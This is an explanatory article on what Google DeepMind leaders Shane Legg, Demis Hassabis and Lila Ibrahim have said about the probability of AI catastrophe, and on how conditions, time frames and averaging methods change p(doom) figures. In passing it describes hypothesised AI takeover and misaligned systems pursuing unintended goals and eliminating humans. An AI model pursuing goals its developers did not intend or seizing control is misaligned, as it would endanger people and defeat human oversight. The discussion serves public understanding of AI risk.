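# What Google DeepMind's leaders have said about the probability of AI catastrophe

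## Google DeepMind's leaders and what a probability of catastrophe means

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence laboratory of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. It develops the Gemini models, and its founders set out to build what researchers now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Since 2011, three of its leaders, Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Lila Ibrahim, have told interviewers that AI could bring about human extinction or something comparably bad. It is hard to determine how likely they think this is, because they have said little on the subject and because the question is incomplete without a specified outcome, time frame and set of assumptions.

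### The laboratory and its leaders

Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. In *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019), Hassabis remembered it as a tiny company in a very unfashionable field. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026). Suleyman left in December 2019 for another job at Google, so his later statements about AI risk are not those of a DeepMind leader.

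Google DeepMind dates from 20 April 2023, when Hassabis (2023) told staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that DeepMind would merge with the Brain team from Google Research into a single unit, which he would lead. According to Google DeepMind, Brain started in 2011 and in 2017 invented the Transformer, the neural network design used in almost all large language models.

Hassabis ran the merged laboratory as chief executive until 5 August 2026, when he and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, announced his new roles in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, while continuing to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. He said he was making the change because AGI felt close and he wanted time for the big picture. As context, Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from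 Google DeepMind CEO role* that the next flagship Gemini model was months late and that senior researchers had been leaving for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over running the laboratory as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. DeepMind no longer has a separate chief executive. Peers argued in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day, so the practical change may have been small. The date of any Hassabis statement about catastrophe still matters, because he spoke as chief executive before August 2026 and now speaks as a chair who advises the people in charge.

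Legg was still chief AGI scientist in September 2026, when *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported on a new platform for essays about AGI, with Legg, Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika as its directors. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) noted that Legg is also its managing editor. In April 2025, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) described him as the leader of the company's AGI Safety Council, an internal body that analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures. He gave his only numerical estimate of the probability of catastrophe in 2011, when DeepMind was a year old and Google did not yet own it.

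Ibrahim, an engineer who had spent much of her career at Intel, had no formal background in AI when she joined DeepMind in April 2018 as its first chief operating officer. In that role she co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews the company's research and projects against its AI principles. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind's chief AI exec started out detasseling corn in Indiana*, reported her promotion in 2026 to another new post, chief AI readiness officer, with the task of helping the world prepare for AI.

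None of the three now runs the laboratory from day to day, though all three hold or have held responsibility for its safety. They also do not necessarily speak for Google when they talk about extinction. The DeepMind Institute attaches a notice to its essays, including those by its directors, telling readers not to take them as Google's official view. An interview answer deserves at least the same caution, because it is evidence of what one well-placed person thinks. The company's technical safety paper of April 2025 has a different standing, because Dragan and colleagues presented it on the company's website as "our views on AGI safety and security".

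### What p(doom) measures

A personal estimate of this kind is usually called p(doom), where "p" stands for probability. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to use the term, in a 2009 comment on the web forum LessWrong, and it spread well beyond such forums in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* defines it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario. An insurer can calculate the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, but there are no past cases of AI catastrophe, so a p(doom) expresses how strongly a person expects one.

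Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from close to zero to 99.99 percent, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they are answering different questions. To tell whether two people are answering the same question, a reader has to check what event each means, under what condition, over what period, and with or without further safety work.

"Doom" can mean several events. Extinction is the death of all humans. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Its probability is therefore at least as high as that of extinction, and may be much higher. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at roughly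 50 percent. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 20 percent, and a journalist could report either number as his p(doom).

Speakers often leave the catastrophe they have in mind vague, and others then interpret it for them. In *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, Royle (2026) cited both neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". Royle explained Amodei's estimate as a remark about our existence, but Amodei's words do not mention extinction, and a future could go really badly in many ways that leave most people alive.

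An estimate also needs to specify which causes of catastrophe it covers. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, such as a terrorist using one to design a pathogen. Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Some people count both under p(doom), while others count only misalignment.

Many estimates of AI risk are conditional, whether or not the speaker says so. They give the probability of a catastrophe if something else is true, such as that someone builds AGI, that someone builds it badly, or that no war interrupts the work. Even "given AGI" is imprecise, because people at Google DeepMind have used more than one definition. Dragan and colleagues mean AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper they were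 introducing, plans for systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The DeepMind Institute's launch essay, as Constantin reported it, requires all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. A system that meets a more demanding definition is presumably more dangerous once it exists, but also likely to arrive later. An estimate "given AGI" could therefore rise or fall with the definition, even if the speaker's views about AI stayed the same.

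The period matters because risk accumulates. A constant risk of 0.3 percent a year comes to about 3 percent over ten years, 9 percent over thirty and 26 percent over a hundred. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent, in Royle's report, covers three decades. When the research project AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023 about the next hundred years, the median answer was 5 percent for extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The lowest of these estimates covers the longest period and the broadest event, so Hubinger and the median researcher in that survey are much further apart than the difference between "above 10 percent" and 5 percent.

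An estimate also depends on what the speaker assumes about other people's efforts, which is easy to overlook. One person may estimate the risk if safety research stops today, while another may give an all-things-considered estimate that includes the effects of the research, regulation and near misses they expect. An all-things-considered estimate may be low only because the speaker expects a great deal of safety work, so a low figure is not a reason to skip that work.

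### The same belief as a large number and a small one

An example with invented numbers shows how far apart two honest reports of a single belief can be. Suppose a forecaster called Mira thinks there is a 4 percent chance that some developer releases a badly made AGI this century. If that happens, she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that AI causes human extinction before the century ends. If it does not happen, she puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1 percent. To get the unconditional probability, which assumes nothing about whether anyone builds the bad system, she weights each conditional figure by the chance that its condition holds:

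P(extinction) = (0.70 × 0.04) + (0.001 × 0.96) ≈ 0.029

Mira can truthfully tell one interviewer "70 percent" and another "about 3 percent" without changing her mind, because the first asked how likely a catastrophe is if AI goes wrong and the second asked how likely one is overall.

A listener also can't work out the unconditional risk from the 70 percent alone. Someone who shares that figure but thinks a badly made AGI is 90 percent likely would put the unconditional risk at about 63 percent. The two of them agree about how dangerous such a system would be but disagree about how likely anyone is to release one, which is largely a question about companies and governments.

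If Mira's 4 percent already allows for the safety research she expects, and she would say 12 percent without it, then her unconditional estimate is about 2.9 percent with the research and 8.5 percent without it. Her conditional estimate is 70 percent either way, because it is the probability of catastrophe given that a badly made system is released. A conditional estimate, however high, therefore cannot show whether work to prevent such releases is worth funding.

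### Three positions

In 2011, Legg gave a range of 5 to 50 percent, which runs from a serious but unlikely danger to an even chance. Hassabis and Ibrahim decline to give a figure and say only that the risk is above zero. The 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues, whose thirty authors include Legg but not Hassabis or Ibrahim, discusses harm that could permanently destroy humanity but gives no probability for it.

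## Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of 5 to 50 percent

Legg gave his range in an email exchange with Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu. From 2011 to 2013, according to *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, Kruel sent researchers questions about AI risk and published their replies. He told them he was not a journalist and wanted to gauge how academics saw the subject. Kruel published Legg's answers on 17 June 2011, although some reference lists give 17 May.

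Kruel introduced Legg as a researcher on theoretical models of superintelligent machines and didn't mention DeepMind. Legg answered in writing, so he had more chance to choose his words than in a spoken interview.

### The question and the answer

Kruel asked what probability Legg assigned to negative or extremely negative consequences "as a result of badly done AI". He then restated the question as a pair of conditional probabilities, the first of which was:

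P(negative consequences | badly done AI) = ?

The vertical bar means "given". Kruel defined "negative" as human extinction and "extremely negative" as human suffering, so on his scale suffering was the worse outcome. He set no time limit and did not define "badly done".

Kruel's sentence and his formula are slightly different questions. The sentence, about the chance of extinction as a result of badly done AI, is most naturally read as the chance that someone builds such an AI and that it then kills everyone. In the formula, the badly done AI already exists. For Mira, the invented forecaster, the first probability was about 3 percent and the second was about 70 percent.

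Legg replied that the answer depended a lot on definitions. He thought humans would probably go extinct eventually and that technology would likely play a part. But he wrote that extinction within a year of "something like human level AI" was very different from extinction within a million years. For the one-year case, he answered "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

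The one-year limit changes the number a great deal. Legg thought human extinction from any cause was more likely than not over a million years, so someone quoting that line of the same email could put him above 50 percent. The limit also means his estimate excludes a case where a human-level system arrives in 2030 and causes human extinction in 2034.

It is less clear whether Legg kept Kruel's condition that the AI be "badly done", because he never repeated those words. He may have taken the condition for granted or replaced it with his own, the arrival of human-level AI. If he replaced it, his range already allows for the possibility that developers build the system well, which makes the estimate much more alarming.

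Legg offered two numbers, 5 percent and 50 percent, each with a "maybe". Other people turned them into a range, but he did not call them the limits of what he believed or rule out 2 percent or 70 percent.

In answer to the second half of the question, Legg said prolonged suffering was quite unlikely. He expected that a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of humans would do it "pretty efficiently", and he did not think anyone would deliberately design a machine to maximise suffering. These reasons don't cover a machine that keeps some humans alive for its own purposes. One LessWrong reader replied that this was more likely than extinction, because most intelligent agents would see some value in history and so would preserve some of the species that started it. If the reader was right, Legg's figures for extinction are too high, and he may have dismissed suffering too quickly.

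### What else Legg told Kruel

Kruel also asked Legg for the years by which he saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming favourable political and economic conditions and no wars or disasters. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050.

Legg's uncertainty about how AI would improve itself probably explains much of the width of his range. Kruel asked how likely a human-level system was to improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours, days or five years. Legg suspected that the people who understood the system would first scale it up to something significantly superhuman, and that the machine would then be likely to improve itself. This second stage could be very fast, or it could be impossible because even the best possible algorithms might gain less and less intelligence from each addition of computing power. He wrote, "We just don't know." Extinction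 within a year of human-level AI is much easier to imagine if self-improvement is fast, so this uncertainty is a good reason to give a range as wide as 5 to 50 percent.

When Kruel asked whether researchers should learn to make AI provably friendly before attempting AGI, Legg called it "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He said researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, and he did not see how they could make something safe without understanding what it was. He thought they could usefully address some theoretical issues, but he expected abstract analysis to be very shaky without a concrete understanding of AGI. A reader objected that understanding AGI is not the same as trying to build it, since researchers could study a range of possible designs, verify that the range is safe and only then explore within it. That is a fair distinction, but it assumes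 researchers could identify the right range of designs in advance, which Legg doubted.

When asked whether AI outweighed other existential risks, Legg called it his "number 1 risk for this century". He put an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens. His ranking assumed that nobody did anything to reduce the risk, as Kruel had instructed.

He also thought the world needed to spend much more on reducing the risk, but that money alone was unlikely to help much and might make things worse. He saw culture as a bigger obstacle than money, and expected the serious study of AGI risk to remain fringe until people began to believe that human-level AI could arrive in their lifetimes. He thought awareness of the risk was too low, but worried that when it rose, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

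### The thesis and the London talk

Legg gave Kruel no argument for either 5 or 50 percent, but his earlier work explains why he took superintelligent machines seriously and doubted that a safety theory would be ready for them.

Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), is about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal intelligent agent. His supervisor, Marcus Hutter, built the model by combining Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction with sequential decision theory. Solomonoff's method quickly learns to predict any sequence with a computable probability distribution, and sequential decision theory deals with choosing actions when each choice affects what comes later. Hutter proved that no other agent can do at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. But AIXI needs infinite computing power, so nobody can build it.

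Legg used AIXI to formalise intelligence without reference to people. He defined it, roughly, as the ability to perform well across a very wide range of environments. This definition does not limit intelligence to the human level, so a machine could in principle score far above humans.

Other results in the thesis are less encouraging about a quick route to superintelligence. *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the Università della Svizzera italiana's notice of the thesis defence, summarises Legg's finding that no algorithm can be both simple and extremely powerful at prediction. Very powerful complex algorithms exist, but nobody can prove that any specific algorithm is one of them. These results concern mathematical proof, and engineers often use methods whose power they have only tested. Still, the results fit with Legg's comment to Kruel three years later that rapid self-improvement might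 turn out to be impossible.

By October 2009 Legg had a scenario with dates. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, described a talk that Legg gave on Halloween to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. On his last slide Legg assumed that three things would be true by the early 2020s:

- Desktop computers capable of a petaflop, or a million billion calculations a second, would be widely available.
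- Researchers would have powerful algorithms that could explain and replicate deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network.
- Neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.

Legg concluded that many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI. He expected some to get promising results and therefore be given time on the supercomputers of the day, which he thought would be a thousand times faster than the desktops. Wood thought this was the dangerous moment, because an algorithm that was almost at human level on a desktop might suddenly become superintelligent on a supercomputer, with unpredictable results.

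The problem on Legg's slide was that no practical theory of Friendly AI would exist by then. "Friendly AI" was the name at the time for research into keeping AI safe for humanity however intelligent it became. According to Wood, Legg observed that the people working on it did not expect significant progress in that time.

Legg also thought the best-known safety group, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), had chosen a bad strategy. In a 2009 blog post, a year before he co-founded DeepMind, he wrote that the institute seemed to him to believe that only a centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system could be safe. He compared this to betting on a single, highly constrained horse and thought it meant almost certain failure. He preferred a parent organisation that would fund several promising teams and drop those that made no progress.

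His forecast about capabilities was only partly right. AI systems became much more powerful in the early 2020s, but mainly because companies trained large language models on huge amounts of text. No near-human algorithm became superintelligent overnight on a supercomputer. His forecast about safety has held up better. His 2025 paper with Shah and colleagues deals with problems that a practical theory of Friendly AI would have solved.

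### Trying to find a midpoint

People who want a single number from Legg may be tempted to take the middle of his range, but the answer depends on the kind of average they use:

Arithmetic mean: (0.05 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.275, or 27.5 percent

Geometric mean: √(0.05 × 0.50) ≈ 0.158, or 15.8 percent

Mean of the log-odds: 1 / (1 + √19) ≈ 0.187, or 18.7 percent

The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks two situations are equally likely. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 percent if rapid self-improvement is possible and 5 percent if it is impossible. The overall chance is then 27.5 percent.

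The geometric mean of 5 and 50 percent is 15.8 percent, which is about 3.16 times 5, just as 50 is about 3.16 times 15.8. This is a sensible way to average quantities that might be wrong by a factor of ten, but it works badly for probabilities because the averages for extinction and survival don't add up to 100 percent. If extinction has a chance of 5 or 50 percent, survival has a chance of 95 or 50 percent, and the geometric mean of those two is 68.9 percent. Adding the 15.8 percent for extinction gives a total of only 84.7 percent.

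Averaging log-odds avoids the problem. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 5 percent is 1 to 19 and 50 percent is 1 to 1. Averaging the logarithms of these odds and converting back gives about 1 to 4.36, or 18.7 percent. The same calculation for survival gives 81.3 percent, so the two add up to 100 percent. Forecasters sometimes use this method to combine different people's judgements.

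The right average depends on why Legg was unsure, which he didn't explain. He endorsed none of the three results, the highest of which is about 1.7 times the lowest.

### From a conditional estimate to an overall one

Taken literally, Kruel's formula means that Legg's figures apply only if someone builds a human-level AI and builds it badly. An overall probability also requires an estimate for each of those steps. Legg gave human-level AI a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2050, but he never said how likely developers were to build it badly, so the 20 percent below is an invented number to illustrate the calculation.

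Low end: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.009, or 0.9 percent

High end: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.09, or 9 percent

Someone who believed Legg's Halloween scenario might put the chance of a badly made system much higher. At 80 percent, the results become 3.6 and 36 percent. The top of the range is still ten times the bottom, because the extra steps multiply both ends by the same factor.

The calculation would be rough even with a better guess for the 20 percent. Legg's 90 percent chance of human-level AI by 2050 assumed no wars or disasters, so he presumably thought the real chance was lower. The result also omits any extinction that would take longer than his one-year limit.

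How much anyone should scale down Legg's numbers depends on the question he thought he was answering:

| What "5 to 50 percent" refers to | Calculation | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, given badly done human-level AI | 0.9 × 0.2 × Legg's figures | 0.9 to 9 percent |
| Extinction, given human-level AI of any quality | 0.9 × Legg's figures | 4.5 to 45 percent |
| Extinction as a result of badly done AI, with no condition | Legg's figures unchanged | 5 to 50 percent |

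The first row follows Kruel's formula and the last follows his sentence. The middle row is perhaps closest to what Legg wrote, since human-level AI is the only condition he mentioned himself. Nobody can tell from the interview which reading is correct, and the low end of the estimate ranges from 0.9 to 5 percent across them.

### How Littman and Demski answered

Kruel put a similar question to Michael Littman, a computer scientist who worked on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. Littman noticed the ambiguity and said he assumed Kruel meant the probability of extinction given badly done AI. He answered "epsilon", a mathematician's term for a positive number as small as you like, and set no time limit. On the reading that follows Kruel's formula, the two men disagreed by more than the difference between their numbers, because Littman gave almost no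 chance to extinction at any time, while Legg gave at least a 5 percent chance to extinction within a single year.

Legg and Littman seem to have disagreed about how far a machine could improve itself by thinking. Littman did not believe that introspection could greatly increase intelligence, even at a superhuman level, because learning requires experiments in the world and experiments take time. He gave a human-level system a 1 percent chance of becoming vastly superhuman within five years, while Legg thought the process might be very fast. Littman also thought that if society collapsed, human stupidity would be the cause. One reader replied that a machine wouldn't need anything like a complete human mind to be dangerous, only great skill at physics and engineering.

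Littman expected human-level AI much later than Legg did, with a 50 percent chance by 2062. His 10 percent date was 2050, which he later admitted was mostly a joke. He had taken it from a straight-line extrapolation of progress on a famous problem in theoretical computer science. Numbers in the series could be fairly casual, but Legg at least made clear that his was uncertain by saying "maybe."

Abram Demski, another of Kruel's respondents, complained that the phrase "badly done AI" influenced the probability, because if nothing bad happened, developers hadn't really done the job badly enough. He then multiplied six rough figures for the steps of one fairly narrow scenario and got 0.0045 percent. This isn't comparable to Legg's 5 percent, because Demski counted only one route to disaster and included the chance of each step along the way.

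Kruel eventually changed the question, and in the latest version he asked for the chance of extinction within 100 years, given an AI that could modify itself and that nobody had proved safe. This was clearer than the question he had sent Legg, but the change means that the extinction figures in his interview series are not all comparable.

### How later lists quote the range

Most readers now find Legg's answer in a list of p(doom) estimates. One of the most widely read online tables gives it as "c. 5–50%", with no mention of badly done AI or the one-year limit. The table has notes explaining the period or event for several other people's estimates, but not for Legg's. It also dates his range to 23 May 2025, the day an editor looked up the interview. Anyone relying on the table would reasonably think that a senior Google DeepMind executive gave this estimate in 2025 rather than 2011.

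*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of superintelligence, quotes the exchange more carefully. It gives the year as 2011 and includes Kruel's question with his definition of "negative". It also keeps the words about one year and Legg's remark that nobody has a good estimate. But it omits Kruel's formula, so readers cannot tell that he was asking for a conditional probability. It also omits the opening of the reply, where Legg said that the answer depended on definitions and contrasted one year with a million.

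Even a complete quotation can mislead in a list like this, because the estimates cover different outcomes and periods. Legg's covers a single year. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who is listed just above him, put one person's chance of dying from AI before 2100 at about 20 percent. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, who is listed just below, put the chance of human extinction at 50 percent over an undefined period.

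Writers have treated his "number 1 risk" remark in much the same way. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an online introduction to the subject, says he believes superintelligent AI will be "the number one risk for this century", but omits Kruel's assumption that nobody does anything about the problem.

### Legg's dates and later interviews

Legg has been consistent about his central date for AGI, but his outer dates have varied more. On 31 December 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was again leaving his prediction unchanged. He described it as a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail to the right, with a peak at 2025 and a mean at 2028. If the curve starts at the end of 2011, it implies a 90 percent chance of human-level AI by the late 2030s, more than ten years before the 2050 date he had given Kruel that summer.

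In the same post he predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. This would be a system with basic, mostly learnt abilities in vision, hearing, movement and language that could solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019 researchers had rudimentary versions of the separate abilities, but apparently nobody had combined them all. DeepMind's Gato, a single neural network that could caption images, hold a conversation and control a robot arm, came close to the description in 2022, though it did not process sound.

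In October 2023 Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still expected AGI around 2028. He repeated the year in December 2025 in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, a podcast interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, but by then he had divided AGI into levels. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reported that he saw a 50 percent chance by 2028 of "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI", which would also match exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later.

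Legg called "human level" a rather vague term in 2011, so it is unclear whether he has kept to his forecast. If he meant a machine with the abilities of a typical person, his date has not changed in fourteen years, but if he meant one that could match the best human scientists and composers, it has slipped to between 2031 and 2034. The ambiguity also affects his extinction estimate, which covered the year after the arrival of something like human-level AI.

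There is no sign that Legg has updated the estimate. In 2025, The Decoder reported his odds for minimal AGI but no probability of catastrophe. In 2023, he signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it also gives no probability. Editors were still adding new estimates to the online p(doom) table in autumn 2026, but for Legg they still relied on his email to Kruel.

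## Demis Hassabis and Lila Ibrahim: above zero, but no number

In May 2023, Legg, Hassabis and Ibrahim signed a public statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. Hassabis and Ibrahim have since answered the p(doom) question in interviews, each time saying that the risk is above zero but declining to give a number.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, released the one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

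Hassabis, Legg and Ibrahim all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which lists them respectively as Google DeepMind's chief executive, chief AGI scientist and chief operating officer. Two of the laboratory's best-known researchers also signed it. They were David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote a standard textbook on deep learning. Another signatory was James Manyika, the Google executive who now directs the DeepMind Institute with Hassabis and Legg. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic.

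The center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to let them see how many others shared it. A statement that hundreds of people will sign has to leave a lot out, and this one gives no probability, time period or account of how AI would cause extinction. Someone who thought the chance was 1 percent could sign it alongside Emad Mostaque, who has put it at 50 percent. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war doesn't imply a probability either, because the priority a risk should get also depends on how much anyone can do about it.

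Hassabis later said he had thought long and hard before signing. He would have liked an extra sentence about the benefits of AI, but he wanted credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk at all, which he associated with people like Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. He added that nobody had any idea of the percentage or the timescale, only that the risk was above zero. He has given similar answers in interviews.

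### What Hassabis has told interviewers

The technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton asked Hassabis directly about the probability of AI catastrophe in Hard Fork's *Demis Hassabis on Chatbots to AGI*, an interview recorded on 21 February 2024 and released two days later. They titled that part of the video "whats your p(doom)?" but didn't define doom or specify a time period.

*Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, a LessWrong post, contains a listener's record of Hassabis's answer about the probability of AI catastrophe, so the wording may not be exact. According to the post, Hassabis took the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun as a sign that nobody knows. He said "It is nonsense to put a probability on it", but he knew the risk was "non-zero" and worth careful debate and research. He wanted people to prepare even if the risk was relatively small, and did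 not explain what he would count as small. He hoped to have a better answer in five years.

Hassabis seems to think that research could eventually support an estimate, but that nobody has done enough of it yet. He would not expect a better answer by 2029 if by "nonsense" he meant that the probability of a unique event is meaningless in principle.

Later in 2024 Hassabis came a little closer to saying how large he thinks the risk is. According to *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind the Podcast*, a listener's notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said that some very famous people see no risk while Hinton sees a lot, and "I'm in the middle." He was placing himself in a debate, and there is no reason to think he meant 5 to 10 percent, the midpoint between zero and Hinton's 10 to 20 percent.

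Hassabis gave his fullest answer in July 2025 on the podcast of Lex Fridman, a computer scientist. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Fridman asked Hassabis for his p(doom), which Fridman explained as "Probability of the human civilization destroys itself?" Hassabis replied that he didn't have a number, because "it would imply a level of precision that is not there", and that he didn't know how other people were getting theirs. He said the risk was "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible", which he found sobering enough.

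Fridman asked about civilisation destroying itself, which could happen without AI, for example through nuclear war. Hassabis's reasons were all about what "these technologies" would do, so his "non-negligible" is about the risk from AI. He did not give a time limit or say whether he meant extinction or a collapse of civilisation that some people might survive.

Axios co-founder Mike Allen interviewed Hassabis on stage in San Francisco on 4 December 2025. TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, a short summary of the conversation, quotes Hassabis calling p(doom) "non-zero" and precise percentages "nonsense because no one knows". He reportedly added that a non-zero risk demands significant resources and attention. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) covers the same interview but omits this exchange, so the quotations depend on TeamDay's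 summary, though they are very close to what the listener heard on Hard Fork.

Nearly two of Hassabis's five years had passed by then, and his answer was no more precise. He told Allen that AGI was perhaps five to ten years away, which means 2030 to 2035. If both timetables hold, he will give his better answer only about a year before the earliest date he gave for AGI.

Hassabis, who moved from chief executive to chair in August 2026, does not seem to have given another answer since December 2025. Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the laboratory, does not seem to have given a public p(doom).

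### Ibrahim's answer

Fortune published Royle's interview with Ibrahim on 6 August 2026. Royle does not quote her question, but presents the answer as Ibrahim's view of how likely AI is to wipe out the human race. "It's not zero," Ibrahim said. "Anything beyond that is just me guessing." She attributed this answer to being an engineer.

Ibrahim and Hassabis both decline to give a number, but for slightly different reasons. Hassabis thinks any number would claim more than anyone knows, while Ibrahim talks only about her own knowledge. She could presumably produce a figure if pressed, but she sees no basis for one and would rather not present a guess as an expert's estimate. She also did not call the risk non-negligible. That doesn't mean she worries less than Hassabis does, since she told Royle that it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk.

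Ibrahim is just as reluctant to predict good outcomes. When Royle asked about Elon Musk's forecast that money won't matter in 2036 and Jeff Bezos's that millions of people will live in space by 2045, she replied that nobody can really predict what a future state looks like. This consistency counts in her favour, because if she refused to put odds on disaster but confidently promised abundance, she would seem to be protecting her company.

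Ibrahim takes this unquantified risk seriously because of her experience. The COVID-19 pandemic reminded her that people do not always see a catastrophe coming. She also thought that during the rise of the internet, and then of social media, businesses had talked too little about what could go wrong and people making investment decisions had been too focused on the present.

### Why Hassabis gives no number

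Hassabis has never set out his argument in steps, but his answers contain all of its parts:

- A number implies that the speaker can estimate the risk with some precision.
- Nobody knows how capable AI will become, how quickly it will improve or how easily people will be able to control it.
- Leading experts who have studied the same technology disagree about the danger.
- No figure is therefore warranted, but the same ignorance means that nobody can claim the risk is zero.

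A meteorologist who gives a 30 percent chance of rain can point to thousands of earlier forecasts and show that when the forecast was 30 percent, it rained about 30 percent of the time. Nobody can do this for extinction, but a listener who hears "12 percent" from the head of an AI laboratory will probably still assume that he has some way of telling 12 percent from 6 or 24.

What happened to Legg's estimate supports Hassabis here. Legg wrote "I don't know" and put "maybe" in front of both of his figures, but the online table included only the figures. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, made a similar complaint about Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent, arguing that the number sounds scientific and so lends authority to a claim she considers wild. Her own article also shows how easily the conditions on an estimate get lost. Hubinger was talking about the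 next decade, but a few lines after quoting him she gives the date as 2030.

The argument depends mostly on the three unknowns in Hassabis's answer to Fridman. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things: AI becomes powerful enough to cause one, it improves too fast for people to correct their mistakes, and developers fail to control it. Someone who had no idea how likely these were might put the chance of each, given the ones before it, anywhere between 10 and 90 percent.

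Low end: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent

High end: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73, or 73 percent

Choosing 50 percent for each of the three steps gives a total of 12.5 percent, while 40 percent gives 6.4 percent and 60 percent gives 21.6 percent. It is hard to imagine evidence that would justify choosing 50 over 40 or 60. The list of steps is also open to doubt, since a catastrophe might happen even if AI improves slowly. Hassabis told Fridman that some problems might turn out to be much easier than researchers expected and others much harder. In this example, that means he does not know whether to start with the lower or the higher percentages.

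His point about experts depends on the standing of those who disagree. As Fortune (2023) noted, Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio all hold the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. They helped to develop the methods behind modern AI and can all read the same research. If that research settled how dangerous AI was, they would probably agree by now. Yet Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement, while LeCun became its best-known opponent. An outsider who adopts Hinton's figure is therefore largely choosing whom to trust.

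Some of the disagreement is about how much attention the risk of extinction deserves, which people can dispute even if they agree on its probability. Fortune also quoted Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, who was upset that Hinton had skipped over the harm AI was already doing to marginalised people to worry about something farther off.

Hassabis's appeal to disagreement is weaker than it would be from most people, because he has worked on AI for decades and can judge the arguments himself. *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis* expresses disappointment that Hassabis seemed unable to choose between Hinton's case and LeCun's, and doubts that he was being entirely genuine.

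Hassabis has criticised LeCun's reasoning. He agrees that there may be a safe way to build advanced AI, and that controlling it may prove easier than people expect, but he does not see how LeCun concludes from this that people will build it safely. He argues that nobody yet knows what the safe way is, and that even if LeCun found it, half the world might build AI in some other way. That is a good objection. Hassabis thinks LeCun is far too confident, so he isn't neutral between the two men, and his criticism gives some idea of how large he thinks the risk is.

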